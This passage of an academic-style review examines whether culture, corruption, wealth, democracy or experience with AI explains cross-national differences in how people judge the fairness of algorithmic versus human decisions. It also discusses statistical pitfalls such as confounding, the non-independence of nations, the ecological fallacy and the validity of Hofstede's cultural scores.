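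Studies of AI that used Hofstede's country scores offer little support for either prediction. In Nakao and colleagues' loan study, no result for power distance remained significant after Bonferroni correction, and Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between power distance and fear of AI. Since neither study compared human and algorithmic decisions, both predictions about the gap remain largely untested.

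### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the most famous cross-cultural study of machine decisions, but it measured what people think a machine should do, not whether they accept its decisions as fair. Visitors to a website chose whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, when someone would die either way. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people were at risk, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

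For each factor, the researchers estimated how much it changed the chance that visitors would spare a character. For example, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. The researchers also grouped 130 countries by how similar their visitors' preferences were. One group contained North America and much of Europe, another included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a third was mostly Latin American countries. The preference for the young was weakest in the second group and strongest in the third.

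Some of these differences correlated with cultural and economic measures. Visitors from individualist countries more strongly preferred to save the larger number of people. Those from countries with weak institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians crossing illegally, and those from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status people more. Economic inequality isn't the same as power distance, since people can live amid large income differences and strongly object to them, so the last result doesn't necessarily mean that people in unequal societies accept hierarchy in matters of life and death.

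The visitors were also volunteers, and many were young, educated men. A sample of millions doesn't correct this, especially if the mix of visitors differed between countries.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, criticised Awad and colleagues' method for forcing people to choose between lives. When they let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, most did. Awad and colleagues defended their method in a published reply. In its favour, visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could ignore it themselves, so age would not have affected their answers. But a person may slightly prefer saving a child and still think it wrong to build that preference into every car. The forced choice records the preference, while Bigman and Gray's question is closer to measuring what people would accept as policy.

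Either way, the experiment concerns which outcomes a machine should choose, not whether people accept its decision. Visitors told the car what to do, but they weren't subject to its decisions or asked about a human driver in the same situation. The differences between countries are evidence that people disagree about the right outcome, much as they do about merit and need, but they don't show whether people would object more to a machine than to a person.

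### Caste, religion and redress

Some researchers think people in different countries might disagree about an algorithm mainly because it can be unfair in different ways, which cultural dimensions miss. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised communities in India, and examined how Indian institutions were using algorithms. They argue that the usual methods for making algorithms fair depend on Western assumptions.

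Most researchers check software for bias by race and gender, but in India caste and religion are also major grounds for discrimination. A bank could test its software for bias against women, find none, and still refuse loans to people whose surnames or addresses suggest a low caste. Indian law also reserves some public jobs and university places for disadvantaged groups. A person who supports these reservations may think software is unfair because it treats all applicants alike.

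Another assumption is that the data describe everyone reasonably well. Sambasivan and colleagues report that half of India's population had no internet access at the time, and that models were fitted too closely to people with rich digital records, typically middle-class men. The software may turn down a poor applicant because it has almost no data on her. Correcting how the model treats people already in the data wouldn't help her.

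Countries also differ in how easily people can challenge a bad decision. In the United States, journalists and researchers exposed errors in facial recognition, and some governments then restricted it. Sambasivan and colleagues found that India had fewer people and institutions able to challenge such systems, and that companies gave Indian users poor means of redress. The same loan software could therefore be less fair in a country where rejected applicants have nowhere to appeal.

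Sambasivan and colleagues also describe an "unquestioning" enthusiasm for AI in the Indian state and media. Indians rated software highly in several of the surveys. They may be comfortable with being judged by it, or they may have heard little about its failures. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed experts chosen for their knowledge of discrimination, so the interviews are good evidence of how algorithms can harm people in India but much weaker evidence of what most Indians think is fair.

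Researchers in Bangladesh have made a similar argument and surveyed users. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) questioned university students in two languages about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. They chose these because Bangladeshis encounter them in daily life, and asked how the type of error, the perceived risk and the user's identity affect judgements of fairness.

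Familiar scenarios help because a student who has never applied for a loan can only guess how a refusal would feel. Rasel and colleagues present the work as a challenge to universal assumptions about AI ethics, but a survey of students in one country can't show that they differ from people elsewhere. Americans might give the same answers about beauty filters. The survey also provides little evidence about decisions with serious consequences, such as who gets a job.

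### Shared standards and local facts

There is also considerable evidence that people in different countries share basic standards of fairness. In *Are perceptions of organizational justice universal?*, Fischer and colleagues (2011) found that dividing justice into distributive, procedural, informational and interpersonal types worked well among employees in 13 nations. The four types were more closely correlated in collectivist samples and those high in power distance, so people there may distinguish less sharply between a bad outcome and a bad procedure. Silva and Caetano describe research in which people of different nationalities and values had similar views on the fairness of employee selection methods. They also mention that both Chinese and American employees responded better to criticism when the supervisor treated them with respect.

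This doesn't refute the argument from India. An American who objects to software that penalises black applicants and an Indian who objects to software that penalises Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, may be applying the same principle. They differ in which facts they recognise as a violation. If a researcher showed both of them a story about racial bias, the Indian might react less strongly because the story meant less to her, and the researcher could easily conclude that she cared less about fairness. If the story were about caste, the American might be the one who reacted less strongly.

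## Could corruption, wealth, politics or experience with AI explain the differences instead?

Countries with different values usually also have different incomes, governments and technology. An Indian and a Dane may disagree about loan software because they grew up with different attitudes to authority, or because they have dealt with very different banks. The main alternatives to a cultural explanation are corruption, wealth, democracy and experience with AI. Any of them could explain why people in poorer countries tend to view AI more favourably in the large surveys.

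### Corruption makes the human alternative worse

Someone who expects officials to take bribes or favour their relatives may prefer software even if they have a low opinion of it. If people in two countries think equally well of loan software, but loan officers in one country often take bribes, the human–algorithm gap should be smaller in that country and could even be negative. In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) mentions this kind of preference as one possible reason why people in countries with weak democratic institutions view AI more positively.

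Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, tested something close to this mechanism, though not across countries. In their first study, 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where a manager made the hiring decision and one where an AI did. Participants thought the AI more impartial, by 4.2 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but about 77 per cent still chose the manager. They also thought a human was more likely to hire them. One participant complained that a machine wouldn't take their charm into account.

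In the second study, 369 people chose between an impartial computer program and a human who favoured applicants of a certain race, gender, age or social class. The decisions concerned hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans.

| What participants knew about the human's bias | Chose the human |
|---|---|
| It would help them | 63% |
| It could help or hurt them | 37% |
| It would hurt them | 19% |

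People's preference for a human decision-maker depends heavily on whether they expect that person to favour them. Corruption could divide people within a country. A businessman whose cousin works at the bank has good reason to want a human to decide, while an applicant without connections has good reason to prefer software. The national average would depend on how many people think they benefit from favouritism.

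Claudy and colleagues also told participants that the program ignored applicants' demographic characteristics, a guarantee that real applicants don't get. If applicants think a bank's managers are corrupt, they may suspect the managers have told the software whom to approve, and corruption would then lower ratings of the algorithm too. The corruption explanation is strongest where people believe officials can't tamper with the software.

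Some evidence counts against corruption as a general explanation. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, describe a survey by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in the less democratic countries had a more positive attitude to AI, but they also trusted government bodies more. If they liked AI because they distrusted officials, we would expect them to trust government less. Dong and colleagues' survey found no significant correlation between the rule of law and fear of AI, which is also evidence against the corruption explanation, though weak.

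Even when officials aren't corrupt, politics can also affect whether people prefer them to an algorithm. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel argue that support for handing government decisions to AI depends on who is in office, because people prefer politicians of their own party to an algorithm. If so, an election could change how many people in a country want an algorithm to decide without changing their cultural values.

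### Wealth and democracy

People in rich countries may have more to lose from automation. An AI doctor replaces a good service where doctors are plentiful, but a poor rural district may have no doctor to replace. People with independent courts and a free press may expect reasons for decisions and object when software decides without explanation.

In *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Howell analysed a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos in 31 countries. People in countries with higher incomes and more education were less willing to trust AI, reported understanding it less and expected less change from it. The most reliable predictor was the country's score on a democracy index, with lower trust in more democratic countries.

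Within countries, however, people with higher incomes and more education generally trusted AI more. This counts against the idea that people distrust AI because they personally have more to lose. If a country's wealth matters, it is probably through conditions that rich and poor people there share, such as the quality of its hospitals.

Howell suggests that people in rich democracies rely on formal institutions to make dealings with strangers safe, while people elsewhere rely more on family and friends. In 2023 hardly any formal institutions regulated AI, so people in rich democracies had little reason to feel safe with it. If this is right, trust in AI should rise in those countries once regulators are in place. Researchers could test this in Europe now that the EU has its AI Act.

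Kiss and Rosa-García studied democracy in more countries. They used a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Melbourne Business School's figures on trust in advanced and emerging economies come from the same survey. Respondents answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. They said how far they accepted the use of AI, how trustworthy they thought it was (for example, whether its output is accurate and its use safe), and how willing they were to rely on it and share information with it.

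Kiss and Rosa-García compared each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. The table shows how many standard deviations each average changes when the democracy score rises by one standard deviation.

| | Democracy alone | Also adjusting for age, sex, education and national income | Also adjusting for AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
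| Acceptance of AI | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.77 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Trust in AI | −0.69 | −0.36 | −0.17 |

Kiss and Rosa-García found that democracy alone accounted for 47 to 60 per cent of the variation between country averages. This relation weakened considerably when they adjusted for other factors, and for trust it was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level even before they added AI literacy. The difference between emerging and advanced economies shrank by about 35 to 45 per cent when they adjusted for democracy.

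They then added a cultural measure, an index of individualism based on the World Values Survey, which was available for 42 countries. They conclude that their results hold after accounting for culture. This is fair for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness in the fullest model, but the estimates for trust are less favourable to democracy. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5 per cent level.

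| Adjusting for | Acceptance: democracy | Acceptance: individualism | Trust: democracy | Trust: individualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only each other | −0.57* | −0.42* | −0.44* | −0.51* |
| Also age, sex, education and income | −0.37 | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.46* |
| Also AI literacy | −0.35* | 0.03 | −0.25 | −0.14 |

When the model included national income but not AI literacy, individualism predicted trust in AI, but democracy was not a significant predictor. From that result alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that culture mattered more than democracy. The model in the last row has 12 predictors for 42 countries, so its estimates may depend a good deal on a few unusual countries.

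The analysis also doesn't rule out uncertainty avoidance or power distance. Kiss and Rosa-García considered Hofstede's scores but left them out because too many of the surveyed countries lacked them. Political culture is one of the five components of the Democracy Index, so adjusting for democracy may already adjust for some of these values. One reason Kiss and Rosa-García give for the relation with democracy is that people learn to defer to authority, which is very close to power distance.

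### Experience with AI

People may trust AI more once they have used it and found it helpful. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies report much more experience with it.

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Have had AI training | 50% | 32% |
| Say they know about AI | 64% | 46% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |

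Experience with AI has an advantage over wealth as an explanation because the same pattern appears within countries and between them. People with AI training trust AI more, and trust is higher in countries where more people have had training. In Kiss and Rosa-García's model, democracy alone explained 49 per cent of the variation in acceptance, and adding AI literacy raised this to 88 per cent.

That figure probably exaggerates the effect of experience. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it and to sign up for training, so some of the link may come from trust leading to experience. The same respondents also supplied the measures of both literacy and trust, and the literacy measures are mostly self-ratings. If people in some countries tend to choose high numbers on any scale, those countries will appear both more skilled and more trusting. Online surveys may miss more of the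 inexperienced people in countries where fewer people are online.

This experience is mainly with tools that people choose to use. Someone who gets good recipes from a chatbot hasn't learned much about software that rejects loan applications. Experience with automated decisions could lower trust, for example if a benefits office's software has wrongly stopped someone's payments. As Kaiser and colleagues' results suggest, whether the experience was good or bad probably matters as well as how much of it people have had.

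### When adjusting removes the effect of culture

These explanations are hard to separate from culture because they tend to vary with it. Countries high in power distance are, on average, poorer and more corrupt. Researchers usually adjust for corruption or income by comparing countries that differ in power distance but are similar in these respects. Whether this is right depends on whether corruption and income influence power distance or result from it.

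Corruption may affect both power distance and the human–algorithm gap. People who live under corrupt officials may come to accept that power is unequal, and they may also distrust human decision-makers. If so, corruption is a confounder, a common cause that makes power distance and the gap correlate even if neither affects the other, and researchers should adjust for it.

Culture may instead influence corruption. If people who accept unequal power don't hold officials to account, corruption could spread, and people could then come to prefer software. Corruption would then be a mediator, a step through which culture has its effect, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

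The two versions can produce exactly the same data. Suppose power distance and corruption have a correlation of 0.6 across countries, and that

gap = −0.1 × power distance − 0.5 × corruption + other causes,

with everything in standard deviations and all numbers invented. A researcher who looks only at power distance finds a slope of −0.1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.4. One who adjusts for corruption finds −0.1. If corruption is a confounder, the effect of power distance is −0.1 and the first researcher has overstated it fourfold. If corruption is a mediator, the full effect is −0.4 and the second researcher has missed three quarters of it. More data wouldn't settle which of them is right.

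Causation could easily run in both directions, since institutions and values have influenced each other for centuries. The effect in this example would then lie between −0.1 and −0.4, so it is sensible to report the results both with and without the adjustment.

To check whether AI had caused the differences in democracy, Kiss and Rosa-García repeated their analysis with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and found much the same relation. But those scores can't rule out an earlier common cause, such as a country's wealth in 1950. When they adjusted for AI literacy, their estimate for individualism and trust shrank from −0.46 to −0.14. Training in AI tools can hardly have made countries individualist, since differences in individualism are much older than the tools. Literacy could be a mediator if individualism has slowed people's take-up of AI, and the smaller estimate would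 then leave out part of culture's influence. Literacy could also reflect an older cause of both individualism and trust, or a habit of choosing high numbers in surveys.

Adjusting for corruption can even create a false relation between power distance and suspicion of government software. Suppose high power distance and a recent civil war both make a country more corrupt, and civil war also makes people suspicious of government software. Among equally corrupt countries, those with low power distance will more often have had a war, because something else must account for their corruption. People there will be more suspicious of the software, and a researcher who adjusts for corruption but not war could wrongly attribute this to low power distance.

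Poor measurement biases the comparison against culture. Hofstede's original scores rest on data more than 50 years old, while researchers can get current figures for income or democracy. Suppose only culture affects the gap, and that culture scores and a democracy index each have a correlation of just 0.7 with countries' true culture. A regression that includes both measures would give them the same coefficient, about 0.47 (ignoring the sign), because they track true culture equally well. If the democracy index tracked it slightly better than the culture scores did, democracy would appear more important than culture.

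Even with perfect measures, researchers need more countries to separate explanations that are correlated with each other. If power distance has a correlation of r with the other explanations combined, researchers need about 1 ÷ (1 − r²) times as many countries to estimate its separate effect as precisely as if it were uncorrelated with them. If r were 0.8, they would need about 2.8 times as many, or more than 80 countries instead of 30.

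### Neighbouring countries are not separate observations

Calculations like these treat each country as independent evidence, but countries copy their neighbours and inherit customs from common ancestors, a problem researchers call the non-independence of nations. Denmark and Sweden, for example, have similar values, incomes and welfare states partly because of their shared history. If people in both countries distrust an algorithm, the second result adds less evidence than a result from an unrelated country would.

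The loss can be large. Suppose a researcher surveys 40 countries in eight regions of five, and that both power distance and the human–algorithm gap have a correlation of 0.6 between countries in the same region (invented figures). For estimating how the two are related, the 40 countries are worth about

40 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 16

independent ones. With 40 independent countries, a correlation of about 0.31 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. With 16, it would have to reach about 0.50.

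Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most cited cross-national studies of economic development and cultural values, 50 of each. Only 42 per cent of the articles on development and 8 per cent of those on values contained at least one analysis that tried to control for the non-independence of nations.

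They also simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other. A standard regression should find a significant relation in about 5 per cent of such datasets. It found one in as many as 77 per cent when both variables were strongly clustered in space, and in 36 per cent when both strongly followed shared cultural ancestry. Controlling for continent, a common remedy, still left false positives in 35 per cent of the spatially clustered datasets and barely reduced them in the datasets that followed cultural ancestry.

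Models that specify how closely each pair of countries is related worked better. Claessens and colleagues measured cultural relatedness by how recently two countries' languages split from a common ancestor, so Portugal and Brazil count as close although they are far apart. Allowing for this relatedness eliminated the excess false positives due to ancestry. Allowing for geographical distance reduced the false positives due to spatial clustering, but the rate was still 23 per cent where the clustering was strong.

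Claessens and colleagues then used these methods to reanalyse 12 published correlations. Four of the six findings on economic development became compatible with no relation, but only two of the six on cultural values did. Being compatible with zero doesn't prove that a relation is absent, and the researchers mostly reanalysed simple correlations rather than the fuller models in the original papers. Still, a correlation between countries' AI attitudes and a cultural dimension, or a rival explanation, deserves little weight until someone has made this check. Kiss and Rosa-García's main models treat their 47 countries as separate observations, so their results for both democracy and individualism may look more certain than they are.

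Non-independence between countries is most serious when researchers relate one country-level variable to another, as *How culturally unique are pandemic effects?* points out. It affects tests of whether preferences for a human decision-maker follow power distance across countries, but researchers can still find out whether people in Japan prefer a human decision-maker by studying Japan alone.

Controlling for relatedness can also go wrong. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) uses simulations to show that doing so by default can remove bias, make estimates more or less precise, have no effect or introduce new bias. For example, if Buddhist traditions make people in several Asian countries more comfortable with machines, a control for shared ancestry may remove the cultural influence the researcher wants to measure. So researchers again have to decide what they think causes what before choosing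 their controls.

### Results that would favour culture

The rival explanations predict different patterns in whose ratings change and when, so researchers don't have to rely only on statistical adjustment to tell them apart. The table uses power distance as its example of a cultural dimension.

| Rival | What it predicts | What would favour culture instead |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The gap narrows mainly because people rate the human lower | The gap still varies with power distance when participants know that the human is honest |
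| Wealth | The gap is wider where human services are better | The gap varies with power distance among countries with similar incomes and services |
| Democracy | People object more to software where they expect reasons and appeals | The gap varies with power distance even when both the human and the software offer these |
| Experience with AI | The gap narrows as people gain good experience | The gap varies with power distance among people with similar experience, and persists as AI use spreads |

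Evidence from within a single country would be especially useful. Everyone in Germany lives under the same government and in the same national economy, so neither can explain why Germans who accept hierarchy react to an algorithm differently from Germans who don't. Personal income, education and experience with AI could still explain it, but researchers can ask participants about those.

Researchers could also compare the children of migrants within one country. If the children of Turkish and Danish migrants in Germany reacted differently to the same loan software, values passed on by their parents would be a more likely explanation than differences between German and Turkish banks. However, the two groups may also differ in income and in how German officials treat them, and a family that has faced discrimination from officials has a reason to prefer software whatever its inherited values.

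## Can a country's cultural score stand in for a person's values?

To find out whether Germans who accept hierarchy react differently to an algorithm from Germans who don't, a researcher has to ask people about hierarchy. Many researchers instead look up the score for each participant's country in Hofstede's tables and treat it as the participant's own, as Nakao and colleagues did with the people who judged their loan model. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) quote one paper that measured managers' cultural background by their "current citizenship (passport status)". Many editorials have called for a ban on this "passport" approach, but according to Taras and colleagues, researchers often keep using the scores and just add a paragraph about the scores' limitations.

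Using a country's cultural score to draw conclusions about individuals leads to the ecological fallacy, which is inferring a relation among individuals from a relation between group averages. *Fashion founded on a flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) describes the classic demonstration, which the sociologist William Robinson published in 1950. Immigrants to the United States were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born there (a correlation of 0.12), but states with a larger share of immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.53), because immigrants tended to settle in states where the other residents were more literate. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the country.

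Hofstede didn't intend his country scores to describe individuals. McSweeney quotes him and his collaborator Michael Minkov calling the dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals", but adds that Hofstede and the GLOBE researchers often ignored their own warnings. Companies make the same mistake. McSweeney repeats a report that DaimlerChrysler's chairman decided against a Japanese manager for a plant in India because "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" didn't go together, even though most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

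### A relation that reverses

An invented data set shows how misleading country averages can be. In it, three people in each of three countries rate their own uncertainty avoidance and their trust in a bank's loan software, both from 1 to 7.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: uncertainty avoidance | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Country A: trust | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
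| Country B: uncertainty avoidance | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Country B: trust | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Country C: uncertainty avoidance | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Country C: trust | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Within every country in the table, each additional point of uncertainty avoidance goes with half a point more trust. Across the country averages, each additional point goes with one point less trust. A researcher who assigned each of the nine people their country's average score would find only the negative relation, and might wrongly report that people who avoid uncertainty distrust software.

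This could happen if people who want settled rules appreciate the software's consistency, while past scandals in country C have made everyone there more anxious and less trusting. Chien and colleagues' student survey came close to a real example. It found a negative relation between the three countries but a positive one among the American and Turkish students.

Asking participants about their own values doesn't solve the problem by itself. A single line fitted to all nine people has a slope of +0.2, which describes neither the relationship within countries nor the one between them.

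### Separating the two relations

Researchers can estimate both relations if they split each person's score into the country's average and the person's distance from it:

Y = a + b_within × (x − country mean) + b_between × (country mean) + country effect + error.

Here Y is a person's trust in the software and x is their uncertainty avoidance. The country effect is whatever else raises or lowers trust for everyone in a country, and the error is whatever else affects that person's trust.

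The coefficient b_within is the expected difference in trust between two people in the same country whose uncertainty avoidance differs by one point, so it is the one to use for claims about people who avoid uncertainty. Laws or wealth that affect everyone in a country equally can't bias it. The coefficient b_between is the expected difference in average trust between two countries whose average uncertainty avoidance differs by one point. Other differences between countries that could explain trust, such as laws or wealth, can affect it.

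In the invented data, a is 8, b_within is 0.5 and b_between is −1. The model gives person 3 in country A a trust rating of 8 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) − 1 × 3 = 6, as in the table.

Among people with the same personal score, trust is 1.5 points lower for each extra point in their country's average score. This is the difference b_between − b_within, here −1.5. For example, person 3 in country A and person 2 in country C both score 5 on uncertainty avoidance, but they rate their trust at 6 and 3. Country C's average is two points higher than A's, and 2 × −1.5 = −3. If only personal values mattered, people in C would trust the software 1 point more than people in A, on average. They actually trust it 2 points less, so something else about the country must be lowering trust.

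The country effect is needed because people in the same country aren't independent evidence about b_between. Suppose that a researcher surveys 500 people in each of 20 countries, and that 6 per cent of the variation in trust that the model leaves unexplained lies between countries. For estimating b_between, the 10,000 people are worth about

10,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.06) = 323

independent ones. A regression that omitted the country effect would give a standard error between five and six times too small.

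The model also works for the human–algorithm gap if each person rates both decision-makers. Y is then the gap between that person's two ratings, and b_within is how much the gap changes with the person's uncertainty avoidance relative to their compatriots'. Researchers should let b_within differ between countries, because Chien and colleagues found no significant relation in Taiwan.

Neither common research design can estimate both coefficients. Nakao and colleagues' country scores don't vary within a country, so they can't be used to estimate b_within. Gupta and colleagues asked Americans about their own values, but b_between can't be estimated from respondents in a single country. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the American survey that countries high in uncertainty avoidance are more critical of biased software.

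### How much values vary within a country

Substituting a country's score for a person's values matters because people in the same country differ in their values. Taras and colleagues analysed 558 studies that had used Hofstede's original four dimensions. They sorted the results into 32 countries and regions and found that 79 to 84 per cent of the variation lay within them rather than between them.

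Each of their data points was the average of a sample, such as a class of students. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so country probably accounts for a smaller share of the variation among individual people. McSweeney reports that nationality accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in answers in Hofstede's own analysis, and for about 2 to 4 per cent when Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang recalculated it. Some of the variation in these answers within countries is noise, so nationality may account for a somewhat larger share of the variation in people's actual values.

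Suppose one person comes from a country one standard deviation above the average of all countries on some value, and another comes from a country one standard deviation below it. If 20 per cent of the variation in that value lies between countries and values follow a bell curve, the first person scores higher about 76 per cent of the time. If 4.2 per cent lies between countries, this falls to about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A researcher who relied on country scores would rank roughly a quarter to two fifths of such pairs in the wrong order.

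Some other groupings separated the samples better. When Taras and colleagues sorted them into seven occupational groups, about half of the variation in power distance lay between the groups. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may be closer in work values to a lawyer in Shanghai than to a construction worker a few blocks away. The share for occupation would also be lower among individuals. Even so, a researcher who compares managers in one country with students in another could easily mistake an occupational difference for a cultural one.

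### Are Hofstede's scores valid for countries?

Critics also doubt that Hofstede's scores describe countries well, which is a separate question from whether they are a good guide to individuals. One reason is that his original respondents all worked for IBM, whose staff were mostly well-educated, well-paid men in office jobs. Some of the samples were also very small. Hofstede wrote in 2013 that his scores for the Arab-speaking region came from 79 employees surveyed in 1967–69 and 62 more in 1971–73, spread over seven countries. *Frequently asked questions*, by The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes country scores, suggests that the original American individualism score may have been too high because most of the respondents were white.

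Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, answered that he had measured differences between countries, which any well-matched set of samples can reveal. If IBM's staff were unusual in much the same way everywhere, the differences between countries would still appear. He had also given some of the questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries at a business school in Lausanne, none of them from IBM, and found the same major differences. All of them answered in English, so translation couldn't explain the result.

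His main defence was that the scores had more than 400 significant correlations with other data, including national income and surveys of whole populations. This is good evidence that the scores aren't random, but weaker evidence that each dimension measures what its name suggests. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, so a score related to wealth will correlate with many other things.

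Another common objection is that the data are old. Hofstede replied that the differences have centuries-old roots, and that he had kept only questions whose results were stable across two surveys. Taras and colleagues found that power distance and uncertainty avoidance have been falling worldwide. If they fell equally everywhere, the order of countries would stay the same. But *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which newer data matched Hofstede's scores fairly closely at first and less closely over time.

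The objections to uncertainty avoidance are more serious. *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (Minkov, 2017) used several existing surveys and a new one of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries, and found that the parts of the dimension don't belong together. Approval of strict rules and laws was associated with collectivism but not with how anxious a nation was. The uncertainty avoidance index also failed to predict most of what it should, including trust, xenophobia and a preference for safe jobs.

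Hofstede's questions were about work, and a defender could object that Minkov's earlier ones were not. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2021) therefore used questions about work goals and stress at work, which over 50,000 people in 47 countries had answered for the International Social Survey Programme. Uncertainty avoidance again failed to appear. Answers to the questions meant to measure it didn't correlate with one another or with Hofstede's index. Minkov and Kaasa conclude that the dimension is an artefact of the IBM data.

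In one notable success, *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples* (2014), Minkov and Hofstede built a new measure from the 2010 European Social Survey that had a correlation of 0.81 with the original scores across 17 countries. With so few countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.93, but even the lower figure is respectable. The index may therefore order European countries reasonably well and still fail worldwide. This supports its use by Nakao and colleagues and Wilczek and colleagues, whose participants were mostly or entirely in Europe, but not its use to compare countries such as Japan and Kenya.

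Hofstede died in 2020, so he couldn't respond to the 2021 paper, but in 2002 he wrote that dimensions are constructs that researchers should drop or replace once they stop explaining and predicting behaviour. By that standard, the worldwide evidence counts heavily against uncertainty avoidance as a dimension.

Minkov concluded that power distance is one aspect of collectivism, because countries high in one tend to be high in the other. If so, comparing countries can hardly show whether people accept an algorithm because they accept hierarchy or because they are collectivist.

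Gerlach and Eriksson gave the power distance questions from Hofstede's newer questionnaire to people in 57 countries, and the results had a correlation of only 0.17 with his published scores. The questions also didn't work as a scale. Their reliability coefficient across countries was −0.71, compared with 0.84 for Hofstede's original three questions. A negative value means countries with high scores on some questions tended to have low scores on others. Hofstede had blamed poorly matched samples when earlier researchers got similar results, so Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the test using only female students aged 18 to 28. The coefficient was still negative, at −0.34. These results show that the newer questionnaire is poor, but not necessarily that the published scores are wrong.

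Researchers who still want to use a country score must also choose between versions. Komisarof and Akaliyski (2025), in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, explain that the Hofstede family's website and The Culture Factor's both carry Hofstede's original scores for power distance and uncertainty avoidance. For individualism, the family's site has kept the original scores, while The Culture Factor replaced them in 2023 with scores based on Minkov's work. The two sets correlate at 0.75. East Asian countries are much closer to the United States in the new set, so whether a study can attribute a difference between Chinese and American participants to individualism could depend on which website the researcher used.

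### Measuring a person's own values

Researchers can't measure participants' individual values simply by giving them Hofstede's own questions. Brewer and Venaik (2014) point out in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* that answers that correlate across countries don't correlate in the same way across individuals. For example, a country with many nervous employees may also have many who insist on company rules, even if they are different people. Adding up one person's answers about nerves and rules would then produce a number with no clear meaning.

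Hofstede also warned against comparing new results with his published scores. In 2013 he criticised two researchers who had surveyed 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in Sharjah and were surprised that the averages differed from those of IBM employees from around 1970. He argued that the students could be compared with each other but not with the IBM employees.

CVSCALE, a questionnaire with 26 statements, avoids the first problem because it is designed to measure five of Hofstede's dimensions in individuals. Its statements on uncertainty avoidance all concern instructions, rules and standard procedures. Someone who dreads the unfamiliar but hates bureaucracy would get a low score, so a researcher who suspects that anxiety makes people reject algorithms would have to measure anxiety separately. Participants also rate how much they agree with each statement, and such ratings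 are difficult to compare between countries.

GLOBE has a different limitation, because managers answer its questions about their society rather than themselves. If one German manager reports more rules than another, we learn that they see Germany differently, but little about whether either of them likes rules. The questions about how things should be come closer to measuring personal values, but a manager who wants more rules may want them for other people. GLOBE is therefore more useful for comparing societies than for estimating b_within.

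The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz used separate sets of values for individuals and societies. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) report ten values for individuals and seven dimensions for societies, including hierarchy and egalitarianism. They also checked whether people in each society agreed enough to justify averaging their answers, which users of country scores rarely do. The drawback is that Schwartz's values don't correspond neatly to Hofstede's. The individual values of security and conformity are related to uncertainty avoidance, but people can value a safe neighbourhood without minding an unfamiliar decision-maker. Hierarchy resembles power distance but describes societies rather than individuals.

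Bets can reveal attitudes to risk and ambiguity without asking people to describe themselves, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't distort the results. But they don't measure uncertainty avoidance, and they need a lot of repetition. In l'Haridon and colleagues' experiment, only about 15 per cent of the variation in ambiguity aversion was between students. If the variation within each student were random, the reliability of an average over k bets would be

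k × 0.15 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.15).

That gives 0.64 for ten bets, and a researcher would need about 23 to reach 0.80. Few online survey participants would tolerate that many before reading anything about a loan.

Noise in a measure of personal values pulls b_within towards zero. If the true coefficient is 0.5 and the measure's reliability within countries is 0.6, a researcher will find about 0.3. An unreliable questionnaire can therefore make it look as if people's values hardly affect their judgments.

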